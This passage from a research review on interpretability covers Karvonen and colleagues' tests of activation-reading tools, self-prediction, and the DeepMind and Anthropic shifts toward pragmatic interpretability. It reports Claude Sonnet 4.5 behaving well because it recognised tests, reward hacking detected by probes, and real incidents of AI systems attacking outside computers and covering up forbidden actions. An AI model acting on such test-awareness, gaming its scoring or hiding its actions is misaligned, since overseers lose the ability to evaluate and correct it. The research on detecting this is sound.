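Karvonen and colleagues attribute the result to a gap in the tools' output, which almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. They had a language model check the NLA's descriptions corresponding to 479 true claims, and it found the link stated explicitly for only three. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. But these mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation, and adding them to its forecast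 raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video streaming website, without naming a channel. Gemma used a tool to look up the goals of a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore attributed the choice to xqc's fame and lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour, from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour. The descriptions may have been accurate about what Gemma represented but still led the predictor to the wrong cause.

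The NLA helped the predictor in another case, where Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot although MiniLM cannot generate text. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished text-generating models from other models. The predictor correctly inferred from this that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would not change the recommendation.

This problem is less serious in audits of planted behaviour, where the planted concept often stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an unplanted behaviour is usually in the prompt, among many other things the model represents.

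The test excluded methods that intervene, such as steering and activation patching. Editing the prompt determines the label, and changing activations is similar enough that a predictor using these methods could measure the answer instead of predicting it. The exclusion is reasonable, but Huang and colleagues predicted errors well with this kind of method. The test also left out tools that trace connections through the weights, which Karvonen and colleagues suggest may be necessary to recover causes. The result is therefore evidence against three ways of reading activations, and much weaker evidence against internal analysis in general.

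The test shows little about the effect of size, because the tools gave no gain on either the 8-billion-weight or the 27-billion-weight model. However, Karvonen and colleagues also ran their system on a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights. The system investigated 1,268 odd behaviours in this model and 1,320 in Qwen3-8B, but only 1,076 claims about the larger model survived the filters, compared with 1,497 for the smaller one. The researchers report that more capable models produce fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. If this holds generally, single-cause explanations will account for a smaller share of larger models' odd behaviours.

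### Whether a model can predict itself

A model might predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer could, because the same weights produce both the behaviour and the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each model on roughly 24,000 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other.

Both models learned to predict well, coming close to Claude Opus 4.8 on new claims. But neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could predict it after training on the same claims. They seem to have learned patterns that any observer could learn from the same examples. Earlier work found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves on a narrower task, where they predicted whether an answer would change without a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage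 may be fragile, or may take more training data to appear on varied tasks.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The conversation in these experiments already contained most of the useful evidence, which left little for the tools to add. They should matter more for questions that changing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe such a case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

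Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, however, and this was affecting how it behaved in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey therefore used steering to suppress the concept of being evaluated. Researchers usually obtain a steering vector v by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. They can then weaken the concept by replacing each activation h with

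h − cv

where c sets the strength of the change. After Lindsey's team did this, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time.

This intervention changed the conclusion about a model that Anthropic was about to release. It did not require identifying a circuit or explaining in detail how the model recognises tests. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

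The 8 per cent is harder to interpret. Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so full suppression might have produced a higher rate. But steering can also cause bad behaviour directly, much as honesty steering produced false admissions in AuditBench. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this approach. The figure also comes from an altered model in artificial scenarios, so it does not predict how often users would see bad behaviour.

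Companies choose which cases to publish and are less likely to publish an investigation that found nothing or misled the researchers, so a few successes don't show how often internal analysis succeeds. It is also seldom clear whether the researchers needed internal analysis to find the cause. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Karvonen's team gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts, and usually in all of them. People who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. A developer with several plausible guesses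 would also still have to find out which one is right.

Outsiders can more easily check cases that involve public models. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had used unlearning, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. The models scored worse on questions about hacking, so the knowledge would seem to be gone if one tested only their answers. But Shone and Dunlap's analysis of the neurons suggested that most of the unlearning methods they tested had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

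Internal signals can also help catch bad behaviour while it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an activation pattern that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire used the pattern to build probes that can monitor models in real time. Such a probe could help a developer even if it did not show what caused the cheating or which prompt would prevent it.

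### Two teams change course

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that the Google DeepMind team had given up this goal in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a practical safety problem, define a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

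They were disappointed by progress in full reverse-engineering, including their own work on it. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long written reasoning and the use of other software. SAEs still make significant errors when reconstructing activations, and there is no sign that these errors will disappear. Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is probably dead.

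Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly measuring how accurately and sparsely the SAEs rebuilt activations. They write that they learned much more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier based on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary classifier, because people could interpret what it relied on. This turned out to be largely false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but they recommend that researchers who already know what they want to study build a dataset for it.

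Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues some basic research, but at different levels of abstraction.

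One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down how. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the computation happens inside the network, black-box monitoring will miss more, which makes methods that read the network more important. Lindsey also points to real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate these, developers need to know what led a model to act as it did.

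Karvonen and colleagues found that three white-box tools added nothing on a question similar to "which part of the context led to this action?" Their models wrote no separate reasoning in the main tests, so the lack of written reasoning alone did not give the tools an advantage. However, the researchers had selected behaviours with clear causes in the prompt, so the tools could still help with causes that a reader cannot find there.

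The two announcements are informed judgements about where research effort is most useful, not measurements of how well structure predicts behaviour. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule out success for more ambitious work, which they describe as one bet among several. Their choice also depends on wanting results within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility that AI will match people at most tasks within two to five years. Someone who expected to have decades could accept all their evidence about SAEs and still try to explain whole networks.

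### The complex-systems objection

Others think the goal of full reverse-engineering was mistaken from the start. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, non-linear connections. Scientists seldom explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule.

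They also consider how short an explanation would have to be. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. A short explanation can cover the usual cases, but it leaves out the rare ones, which are often the most dangerous.

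The argument about length is convincing for a complete explanation of a language model, but an explanation of one behaviour can be short because it leaves out everything else. The explanation of the induction head, for example, takes one paragraph and correctly predicts that models will copy random strings. Size is also not the only obstacle to a complete explanation, since ARC could not fully explain Hilton's network of 432 weights, which would fit in about two kilobytes.

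The point about rare cases has more support. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, for example, worked much less well with unfamiliar labels.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that more than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of practical value. One of their examples is a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers tried a different dataset. Their article came out before Tigges and colleagues presented evidence that short descriptions can predict much of what strongly active neurons do.

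Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead working with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that individual parts reveal little. The Sonnet 4.5 case supports their recommendation, because a single direction was enough to change the result of a safety test. But working at a higher level than single neurons does not by itself reveal what causes a behaviour. Activation oracles and NLAs also work with whole activations, and they gave no gain in the test on prompt edits.

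Many researchers still pursue the original goal. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff. Supporters of the goal have replied more directly to the DeepMind team than to Hendrycks and Hiscott. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argues that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The researcher says that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from smaller steps.

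*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how pragmatic interpretability work measures success. Studying a network's internals takes extra effort, yet the results are compared with those of black-box methods, which don't require that effort. Work therefore survives if it beats those methods on a particular task, whether or not it leads to understanding. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving the measure.

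These replies defend the goal but give no evidence that anyone can reach it. The choice in the forum post may also be less stark than it seems, because Nanda and colleagues count a correct prediction from a hypothesis as a valid measure of progress, even if the prediction has no immediate use. In their example, the hypothesis is that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply.
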